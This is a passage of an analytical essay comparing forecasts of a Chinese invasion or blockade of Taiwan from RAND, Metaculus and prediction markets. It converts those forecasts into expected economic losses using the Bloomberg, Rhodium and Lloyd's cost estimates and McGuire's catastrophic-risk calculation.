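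| Manifold | May 2026 | Invasion, before 2027 | 24 | 7% | 11% |
| Orrery, on Polymarket | July 2026 | Invasion of any inhabited part, by end of 2027 | – | 13% | 10% |

As annual rates, the invasion forecasts run from about 3% to 12%, a much narrower spread than the raw percentages. The real-money and play-money markets are all at 10% or above, while the Metaculus forecasts of an invasion are at or below 6%. RAND's rate is the lowest in the table, and differences in definition can't explain this, because its question covered more kinds of attack on the main island than the others did.

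### Why do the rates differ?

Part of the answer may be that forecasters expect the danger to come later. If the risk of an invasion is 2% a year until the end of 2027, in line with the RAND crowd, it would have to rise to about 11% a year in 2028 and 2029 for the total to reach Metaculus's 25% before 2030. That increase is steep but not absurd. Taiwan elects a president in 2028, and ICDS expects China to choose a full new Central Military Commission only at the Communist Party congress in late 2027. The analyst Amanda Hsiao, quoted by Improve the News, argued in March 2026 that the purges had in effect ruled out an invasion "for at least the next two years".

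Metaculus's own short-term forecasts point the same way. Its 0.4% for the last six weeks of 2025 implies about 3% a year, the top of RAND's range. The two crowds nearly agree about the next few weeks but differ more over longer periods. Metaculus's figure for the whole period before 2028 already implies 5% a year, and the two crowds seem far apart on 2030.

The same explanation fits the blockade forecasts poorly. If the risk of a blockade were again 2% a year until the end of 2027, it would have to rise to about 23% a year in 2028 and 2029 to produce Metaculus's 40%. The blockade forecasters do not seem to expect such a spike, since their two figures also imply a risk of about 14% a year from 2030 to 2034. A steady 12% a year would mean a 6% chance over six months, six times the chance RAND's forecasters gave in the same month for a blockade, an invasion or any other attack on the main island.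 Either the 90 Metaculus forecasters were much more worried than RAND's, or they had a milder kind of blockade in mind.

RAND's and Metaculus's forecasters also updated their forecasts differently. RAND's forecasts expired after a month, so its forecasters had to enter new ones. Metaculus opened its blockade question in 2023, and by late 2025 it had only five comments, which suggests that few people were debating it. The 40% and 70% look like the weakest of the Metaculus figures, and it would help to repeat any cost estimate based on them with a much lower number.

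The two Metaculus forecasts from January 2025 are also odd because they imply that the risk falls, from an average rate of 5.8% a year before 2030 to about 2.6% a year from 2030 to 2034. Some forecasters may think that the late 2020s are the most dangerous period. Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the implied risk in later years, because each quiet year is some evidence that the risk was low all along. A forecaster who considers 1% and 10% a year equally likely should answer 22% for five years and 36% for ten, equivalent to average rates of 5.0% and 4.5% a year.

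A third possibility is that people don't adjust enough for longer periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, which compared forecasts over five, ten and 25 years. Most people who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods, judged by the compounding formula. If Metaculus forecasters do the same, either the 34% for 2035 is too low or the 25% for 2030 is too high, but the pattern alone doesn't show which.

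### What do the quiet years prove?

The questions about a Chinese attack that have closed so far resolved No. In November 2020, a crowd on the platform that later became RAND's gave a 5% chance that China would invade by the end of May 2021, equivalent to about 9% a year (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the Chinese People's Liberation Army invade Taiwan by May 31, 2021?*, 2020). In the 2024 round of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's six-month question, 82 forecasters ended at 0%, as did 65 in another round. The question to which the superforecasters gave 14% also resolved No, because no conflict on that scale broke out before 2026.

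Such a record barely separates good forecasts from bad ones. If the chance of an attack is 2% a year, the probability of five years without one is 0.98⁵, or 90%. At 5% a year it is 77%, and at 10% it is 59%. Five years without an attack therefore favour the 2% forecast over the 10% forecast by only about 1.5 to 1. It would take about 74 such years to favour 2% over 5% by 10 to 1.

Taiwan has gone more than 75 years without a Chinese invasion of the main island, and the superforecasters used that history as a starting point. One of them noted that if the risk in every five-year period were above 50%, the chance of reaching 70 years without an invasion would be about one in 16,000. This is a sound argument against a 50% forecast, but it is much less useful for choosing between 2% and 5%, because for most of that time the PLA had no realistic means of crossing the strait. The base rate is also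 for invasions of the main island, while the panel was forecasting a conflict with at least 100 deaths. The fighting over outlying islands in 1954–55 and 1958 killed more than that.

Forecasters gain little from precision on questions like these. Platforms commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If nothing happens, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 3% forecast scores 0.0009, although 3% is three times the risk. In the 2024 round, the five most accurate of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's 82 forecasters each beat the crowd by 0.0002. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophic risks, because it penalizes forecasters far more heavily than the Brier score does for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

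Some closed questions are weak tests of forecasters' accuracy. The final forecast on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Chinese security or paramilitary forces take possession of any island* (2022) was 1%, but it was made on the day of the deadline, when China had no time left to act. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China seize control of any Taiwanese-occupied feature* (2022) cites a more useful earlier forecast, which gave a 6% chance that China would seize a Taiwanese-held feature in the South China Sea within six months.

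Questions about smaller, more frequent incidents should test forecasters faster. One on Good Judgment Open, about Chinese military flights over Taiwan's main island or its territorial waters, resolved No in December 2025, when the final forecast from 156 people was 11%. The next version, *Will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic of China of flying*, stood at 70% in March 2026. If forecasters gave 70% to several such events and few happened, that would suggest they overestimate these incidents. It still wouldn't show how well they can forecast an invasion, which depends on a decision China's leaders have never taken.

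### Evidence from other forecasts

Tetlock and colleagues offer the closest thing to a long-range test. In 1997, they asked 34 forecasters how likely borders were to change in 40 disputes, including the one between China and Taiwan, within five, ten and 25 years. Nine of the 34 were specialists who had written on secession, civil war or border disputes. By 2022, nine of the 40 disputes had ended in a change. The specialists did no better than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.097 against 0.092, where lower is better. Both groups beat a rule that applied the average rate of change to every case. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, about 2.5 times as fast as in a parallel set of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons.

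The result weakens the case for preferring a panel of Taiwan specialists to a general crowd on long-range questions, though nine experts are a very small sample. Forecasts in the study were also too low on average at all three horizons, which is some reason not to dismiss the higher forecasts, although the shortfall was statistically significant only at five years. Part of the shortfall may come from the answer scale, which moved in steps of ten points, so forecasters had to round small risks to 0% or 10%. Across the study's two topics, 65% of all answers were zero.

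The 40 disputes also suggest a rough base rate of about 1% per dispute per year (nine border changes in 25 years), which is below every figure in the table. But that rate counts only border changes, so it leaves out invasions that fail. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 13% chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030, about half their earlier figure for an invasion. The superforecasters of 2021 put China's chance of winning a war before 2026 at 57%.

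Betting markets tend to make the opposite mistake and overprice unlikely events. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias. It is best known from horse racing, where bets on outsiders lose more on average than bets on favourites. Long-dated contracts can also stay overpriced because betting against them ties up money. To profit from an inflated price of 13 cents, a trader must buy the opposite side for 87 cents and wait 17 months to collect a dollar if there is no invasion. If that money earns no interest on Polymarket but could safely earn 4% a year elsewhere, the trade only breaks even when the true chance of an invasion is about 8%. Traders who think the chance is 8% would then have no reason to push the price below 13%. An 8% chance over 17 months is roughly 6% a year, much closer to Metaculus. Lost interest explains much less of the 2% price in April 2026, because that contract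 had only two months to run.

There is some evidence against discounting market odds on all war bets. Francis (2026), in *Prediction Market Odds*, reported that large bets on unlikely military events on Polymarket win 52% of the time, possibly because some bettors have seen classified information. If long shots were always overpriced, such bets would win less often than their prices imply. But people who place large bets may be unusually well informed. A leak could help someone bet on an operation that commanders have already ordered, but it would help much less with an invasion before the end of 2027 if Xi has not yet decided. A sudden jump in the price would therefore be more informative than its usual level.

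## What expected loss do the probabilities imply?

To weigh a small chance of an enormous loss, economists multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The total is the expected loss:

expected loss = p₁ × C₁ + p₂ × C₂ + …

Each p is the probability of an outcome within some period, and each C is its cost. A 10% chance of losing $10 trillion gives an expected loss of $1 trillion, although the actual loss would be either $10 trillion or nothing.

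The formula works only if the outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility. For Taiwan, four outcomes are enough: no attack, a blockade without an invasion, an invasion in which the United States stays out, and an invasion in which the United States fights.

Forecasting sites' probabilities for a blockade and an invasion can overlap, because both could happen. Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance of a blockade and a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. If a blockade costs roughly $5 trillion and a war roughly $10 trillion, multiplying each cost by its probability and adding the results gives $2 trillion + $2.5 trillion = $4.5 trillion. But if every invasion includes a blockade, the chance of a blockade without an invasion is only 15%, and the expected loss is $0.75 trillion + $2.5 trillion = $3.25 trillion. The first sum is too high in that case because it adds $5 trillion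 for a blockade that the $10 trillion cost of a war already includes.

The 40% is a weak forecast, but it has a limited effect on the total expected loss. Cutting the chance of a blockade alone from 15% to 5% lowers the total only to $2.75 trillion, because most of the loss comes from the invasion.

### What would an attack cost?

The round figures come from Bloomberg Economics, which estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion in its first year and a blockade $5 trillion. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) repeated both estimates. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics (2026) raised its estimate for a war to $10.6 trillion, which Dobell's *What a Taiwan war would mean* (2026) cited in June. As a share of world output, the estimated cost of a war fell from 10.2% to 9.6%. The update put the cost of a blockade at 5.3% of world output,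 or about $5.9 trillion.

The war in this model is severe. China invades, the United States fights, and all trade between them stops. American allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, fighting closes ports across East Asia, and markets panic about as badly as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Outside China, production of advanced electronics falls by 75%, and output in other industries that use chips falls by 65%. In the blockade, advanced electronics production falls by 60% and output in the other industries by 30%, while China and the United States keep trading under 50% tariffs.

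The other widely quoted estimate is Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, which the research firm published in December 2022. It covers only a blockade and puts "well over two trillion dollars" of yearly economic activity at risk. Its three main parts add up to about $2.4 trillion:

- $1.6 trillion in revenue at companies that need Taiwanese chips
- $565 billion in Taiwan's other trade
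- $270 billion in China's trade, lost because banks would stop financing it

Chips therefore account for about two-thirds of Rhodium's figure. Bloomberg Economics attributes its blockade loss "largely" to chips and the rest mainly to trade tensions. Its total is hard to split further because the model counts only the larger of two shocks for each industry, the chip shortage or the lost exports. Without the chip shortage, some of the same factories would still lose output because they had fewer customers.

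Rhodium expressly did not estimate lost GDP. Its figure is for lost revenue, which overstates lost GDP because a carmaker's revenue, for example, includes the steel and tyres it buys. But Rhodium also left out sanctions, military escalation and knock-on effects, which it thought could add trillions. Two Rhodium analysts have since blurred the distinction between revenue and GDP in *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Glaser, Greitens and colleagues, 2025), calling the figure a cost of "at least $2-$3 trillion". A later study by Rhodium and the Atlantic Council put the cost of full G7 sanctions on China at $3 trillion, Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post. Adding that to the blockade figure gives a total close to Bloomberg's, but the match is partly luck because both Rhodium studies count some of the same trade with China.

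Estimates of the chip loss alone vary even more. Avril Haines, then US director of national intelligence, told senators in 2023 that losing TSMC's output would cost the world $600 billion to $1 trillion a year at first, according to Reuters (2023). A confidential 2022 McKinsey report for the US chip industry projected much larger losses, with output falling by $2.5 trillion (11%) in the United States and $2.8 trillion (16%) in China, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Bloomberg's blockade scenario includes tariffs as well as lost chips, yet its estimated losses are only 3.2% for the United States and 8.9% for China.

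The loss depends mainly on how far manufacturers can work around a missing part. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a 30% shortage of chips cuts production by 30%. It calculates that a war would cost more than 15% of world output if any shortage completely stopped production in every industry that uses chips. The loss would be smaller if companies found substitutes or had large stocks. Bloomberg expects stocks to run out within weeks, but according to the McKinsey report, many big American technology companies could keep going for several months.

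None of these estimates fully reflects the recent boom in AI investment. Even Bloomberg's 2026 update uses trade data from 2022 and chip capacity from 2024. Bloomberg warns that a stock market crash and a slump in AI spending could push American losses above its estimate. According to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, TSMC's 20 largest customers were worth about $7.4 trillion in January 2024. Two years later, the top ten alone were worth $14 trillion. A fall in share prices is not itself a loss of GDP, but households and companies spend less when their wealth shrinks. New factories in Arizona should eventually reduce the damage. But when TSMC made its first Nvidia AI chip there in 2025, the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that connects it to other chips.

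### A worked example over five years

The table converts three annual hazard rates into the chance of an invasion within five years. The third column multiplies that chance by a loss of $10 trillion. The last column adds the expected loss from a blockade without an invasion, assuming it costs $5 trillion and has the same annual rate as an invasion. In that column, whichever comes first rules out the other, and a blockade that grows into an invasion counts as an invasion.

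| Annual rate of invasion | Chance in five years | Expected loss, invasion only | Expected loss with blockade-only outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | $0.49 trillion | $0.71 trillion |
| 2% | 9.5% | $0.95 trillion | $1.36 trillion |
| 5% | 22% | $2.2 trillion | $2.95 trillion |

The RAND crowd's forecast implied a risk of about 2% a year for all serious attacks combined. If half of that risk is a blockade alone, the first row applies, and the expected loss is $0.71 trillion. Metaculus's figures gave $3.25 trillion over roughly the same length of time. The choice of forecast therefore changes the expected loss more than fourfold, even with the same cost estimates.

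These sums still assume that the United States joins every war. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that it would intervene at 62%, according to *Formosa*, an essay by McGuire and Ottinger on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bloomberg gives no cost for an invasion without US intervention, so the next table uses $5 trillion as a placeholder, on the reasoning that chip exports would stop much as they would in a blockade. The table splits the 2% row into all four outcomes.

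| Outcome within five years | Probability | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.9% | $0 | $0 |
| Blockade only | 9.1% | $5 trillion | $0.45 trillion |
| Invasion, US stays out | 3.4% | $5 trillion | $0.17 trillion |
| Invasion, US fights | 5.6% | $10 trillion | $0.56 trillion |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **about $1.2 trillion** |

Spread over the five years, that is about $240 billion a year, or 0.2% of world output.

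### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to multiply the probability of one event by the cost of another. A Metaculus forecast can resolve Yes once about 1,000 Chinese troops are on the island, even if the war ends in a week. Polymarket's 13% for the end of 2027 also covers the capture of an inhabited outlying island such as Kinmen. Multiplying 13% by $10 trillion gives an expected loss of $1.3 trillion. Suppose half of the 13% is the risk of losing only an outlying island, and that this would cost the world $1 trillion (both figures are invented). The expected loss then drops to about $0.7 trillion.

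The assumed duration causes a similar mismatch. Bloomberg Economics counts a full year of losses in both scenarios, mainly for simplicity, though it considers a war of a few months plausible and expects a real blockade to end much sooner than a year. Its first-year figures are therefore too high for a typical case, but they leave out later losses, which could be large if the fighting wrecked Taiwan's chip plants.

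Bloomberg gives no numerical probabilities for these scenarios, but it calls the chance of a war or a total blockade "low". It considers rising tension short of a major crisis the most likely of its five scenarios, and that would cost only 0.2% of world output in the first year.

Cost and probability may also depend on each other. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics found some reassurance in its estimate of a $10 trillion loss, because a loss that large gives every government a strong reason to avoid war. China's own share of the damage should deter Beijing. In the 2026 model, a blockade costs China 8.9% of its GDP, nearly as much as the 11% it would lose in a war. Choosing a blockade over a war would reduce the world's loss much more than China's.

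American chip executives made a version of this argument in 2021, when officials briefed them on the danger to Taiwan. They doubted that Xi would do so much harm to his own economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told them that autocrats sometimes accept such harm.

The Rhodium analysts in the volume by Glaser and colleagues take a position between the two. They think economic costs would restrain Beijing in a limited operation meant to send a political signal, since China relies on exports for growth and would want a quick return to normal, but that a leadership that had decided on a major war would treat the economy as secondary. This seems right, and it implies that economic costs are better at deterring a blockade than an invasion.

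Forecasters presumably allow for deterrence already, so there is no need to lower their probabilities to account for it. But an estimate of expected loss can be wrong if it changes the cost of a war and leaves the probability fixed. Suppose new factories outside Taiwan halved the cost of a war from $10 trillion to $5 trillion, but Beijing, with less to lose, became more willing to fight and the risk rose from 5% to 8%. The expected loss would fall by only 20%, from $0.5 trillion to $0.4 trillion.

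The expected loss also depends on how a group's forecasts are combined. The superforecasters' 14% and the TRIP scholars' 10–19% were both medians, which don't reflect how far the highest answers lie from the middle. If four forecasters say 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, the median is 7.5% but the mean is about 14%. For a $10 trillion war, the median gives an expected loss of $0.75 trillion and the mean gives $1.4 trillion. Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, but that is a strong assumption. Most of the mean comes from the forecaster who said 40%, and without that forecast it falls below 6%.

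### The insurers' estimate

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has published a probability-weighted loss for a scenario close to a Taiwan war. *Counting the economic cost*, produced with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, models a superpower invading a major economy and disrupting trade routes and chip supplies, though it does not name Taiwan. The world would lose $14.5 trillion over five years if the conflict happened, and the expected loss is $1.4 trillion (Cyprus Mail, 2024).

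Dividing the second figure by the first gives a probability of just under 10%. If that covers the same five years as the losses, it is about 2% a year, the same as the RAND crowd's rate. The agreement means little, because Lloyd's based its probability on the number of wars of each size since 1947, not on any view of Chinese intentions. Wars between superpowers have been so rare since then that the probability must depend heavily on what the modellers chose to count.

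The $14.5 trillion figure is a weighted average of three cases, which range from $7.8 trillion for a war settled within a year to $50 trillion for a three-year war involving many countries. To produce that average, the worst case can have a weight of at most about 16%, and at that weight it would account for more than half of the total. A company that planned for a $14.5 trillion shock would be preparing for a war worse than the mildest case but far less serious than the worst.

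American officials tend to give costs without probabilities. In 2022, the State Department shared with allies an estimate it had commissioned from Rhodium, which put the cost of a blockade at $2.5 trillion (investingLive, 2022). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that losing Taiwan's chips would be "an economic apocalypse". Such estimates can justify preparing for a crisis, but deciding how much to spend on preparation also requires an estimate of how likely the crisis is.

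### The risk of a global catastrophe

In Bloomberg's scenario, the war stays within the Asia-Pacific, spares the Chinese and American homelands, and involves no nuclear weapons. Joel McGuire, a highly ranked Metaculus forecaster who says he is not a Taiwan expert, tried to estimate some of the risks this excludes. In an essay edited by Lily Ottinger, he calculates that an invasion would add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 points, and AI and biological disasters together account for 0.6.

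The nuclear part is a product of three probabilities:

37% (invasion within ten years) × 50% (US intervenes) × 5% (nuclear war, given both) = 0.9%.

The 37% comes from about 800 forecasters, while McGuire's own estimate is 25%. The 50% is McGuire's estimate, compared with 62% on Metaculus. Using his estimates for every step gives a result of 0.6%. Using the crowd's 37% and 62% for the first two steps raises it to 1.1%.

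McGuire's 5% is a guess, and he gives reasons for both a lower and a higher figure. Nuclear powers have often fought limited wars or accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons, but a conventional strike could hit Chinese nuclear missiles by mistake and look like the start of a nuclear attack. One of the forecasts he cites in support gives a 5% chance that an incident leads to a nuclear exchange with at least one death, whereas killing a tenth of humanity means more than 800 million deaths. McGuire treats the two as nearly the same event because he expects any nuclear war between China and the United States to involve a large part of their arsenals. If some nuclear exchanges would stop early, 0.9% is too high.

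McGuire introduces his calculation for AI and biology with "let's make up some numbers". He starts from a combined 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100, based on averages of expert and superforecaster estimates. He then assumes that people could prevent 40% of this risk, that 75% of the preventable part requires international coordination, and that 65% of that depends on China and the United States working together. About 2 percentage points of the risk therefore depend on their cooperation. An invasion would end cooperation for perhaps 25 of the next 75 years, a loss of one-third, which gives 0.64 points.

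The two parts shouldn't be added directly, because the 0.9 percentage points for nuclear risk already include the 37% chance of an invasion, while the 0.64 points for AI and biological risk assume that an invasion has happened. If an invasion is certain, the nuclear part is 2.5 points and the total is about 3.1. If an invasion has a 37% chance, the AI and biological part shrinks to 0.24 points and the total is about 1.2. McGuire estimates 13 million expected deaths by applying the combined risk to a tenth of the world's population. Using the 1.2-point total instead reduces that estimate to just under 10 million.

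Among other objections in the comments, one reader pointed out that, on McGuire's model, the world would be safer if the United States let Taiwan fall. McGuire agreed that a zero chance of American intervention would cut the risk by about one point. His total leaves out the harm a Chinese victory might do to democracies elsewhere, which he discusses but does not quantify.

Several commenters thought he had missed the largest effect, the loss of Taiwan's chip plants. Destroying them might delay advanced AI by a couple of years and give researchers more time to make it safe. But once companies rebuilt the supply chain, China might hold a larger share of the best chips, which could make the race to build powerful AI closer and more dangerous. One commenter added that an invasion might make an international agreement on AI more likely. Nobody in the discussion estimated the size of these effects,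 and if the delay outweighed the rest, an invasion would lower the risk from AI instead of raising it.
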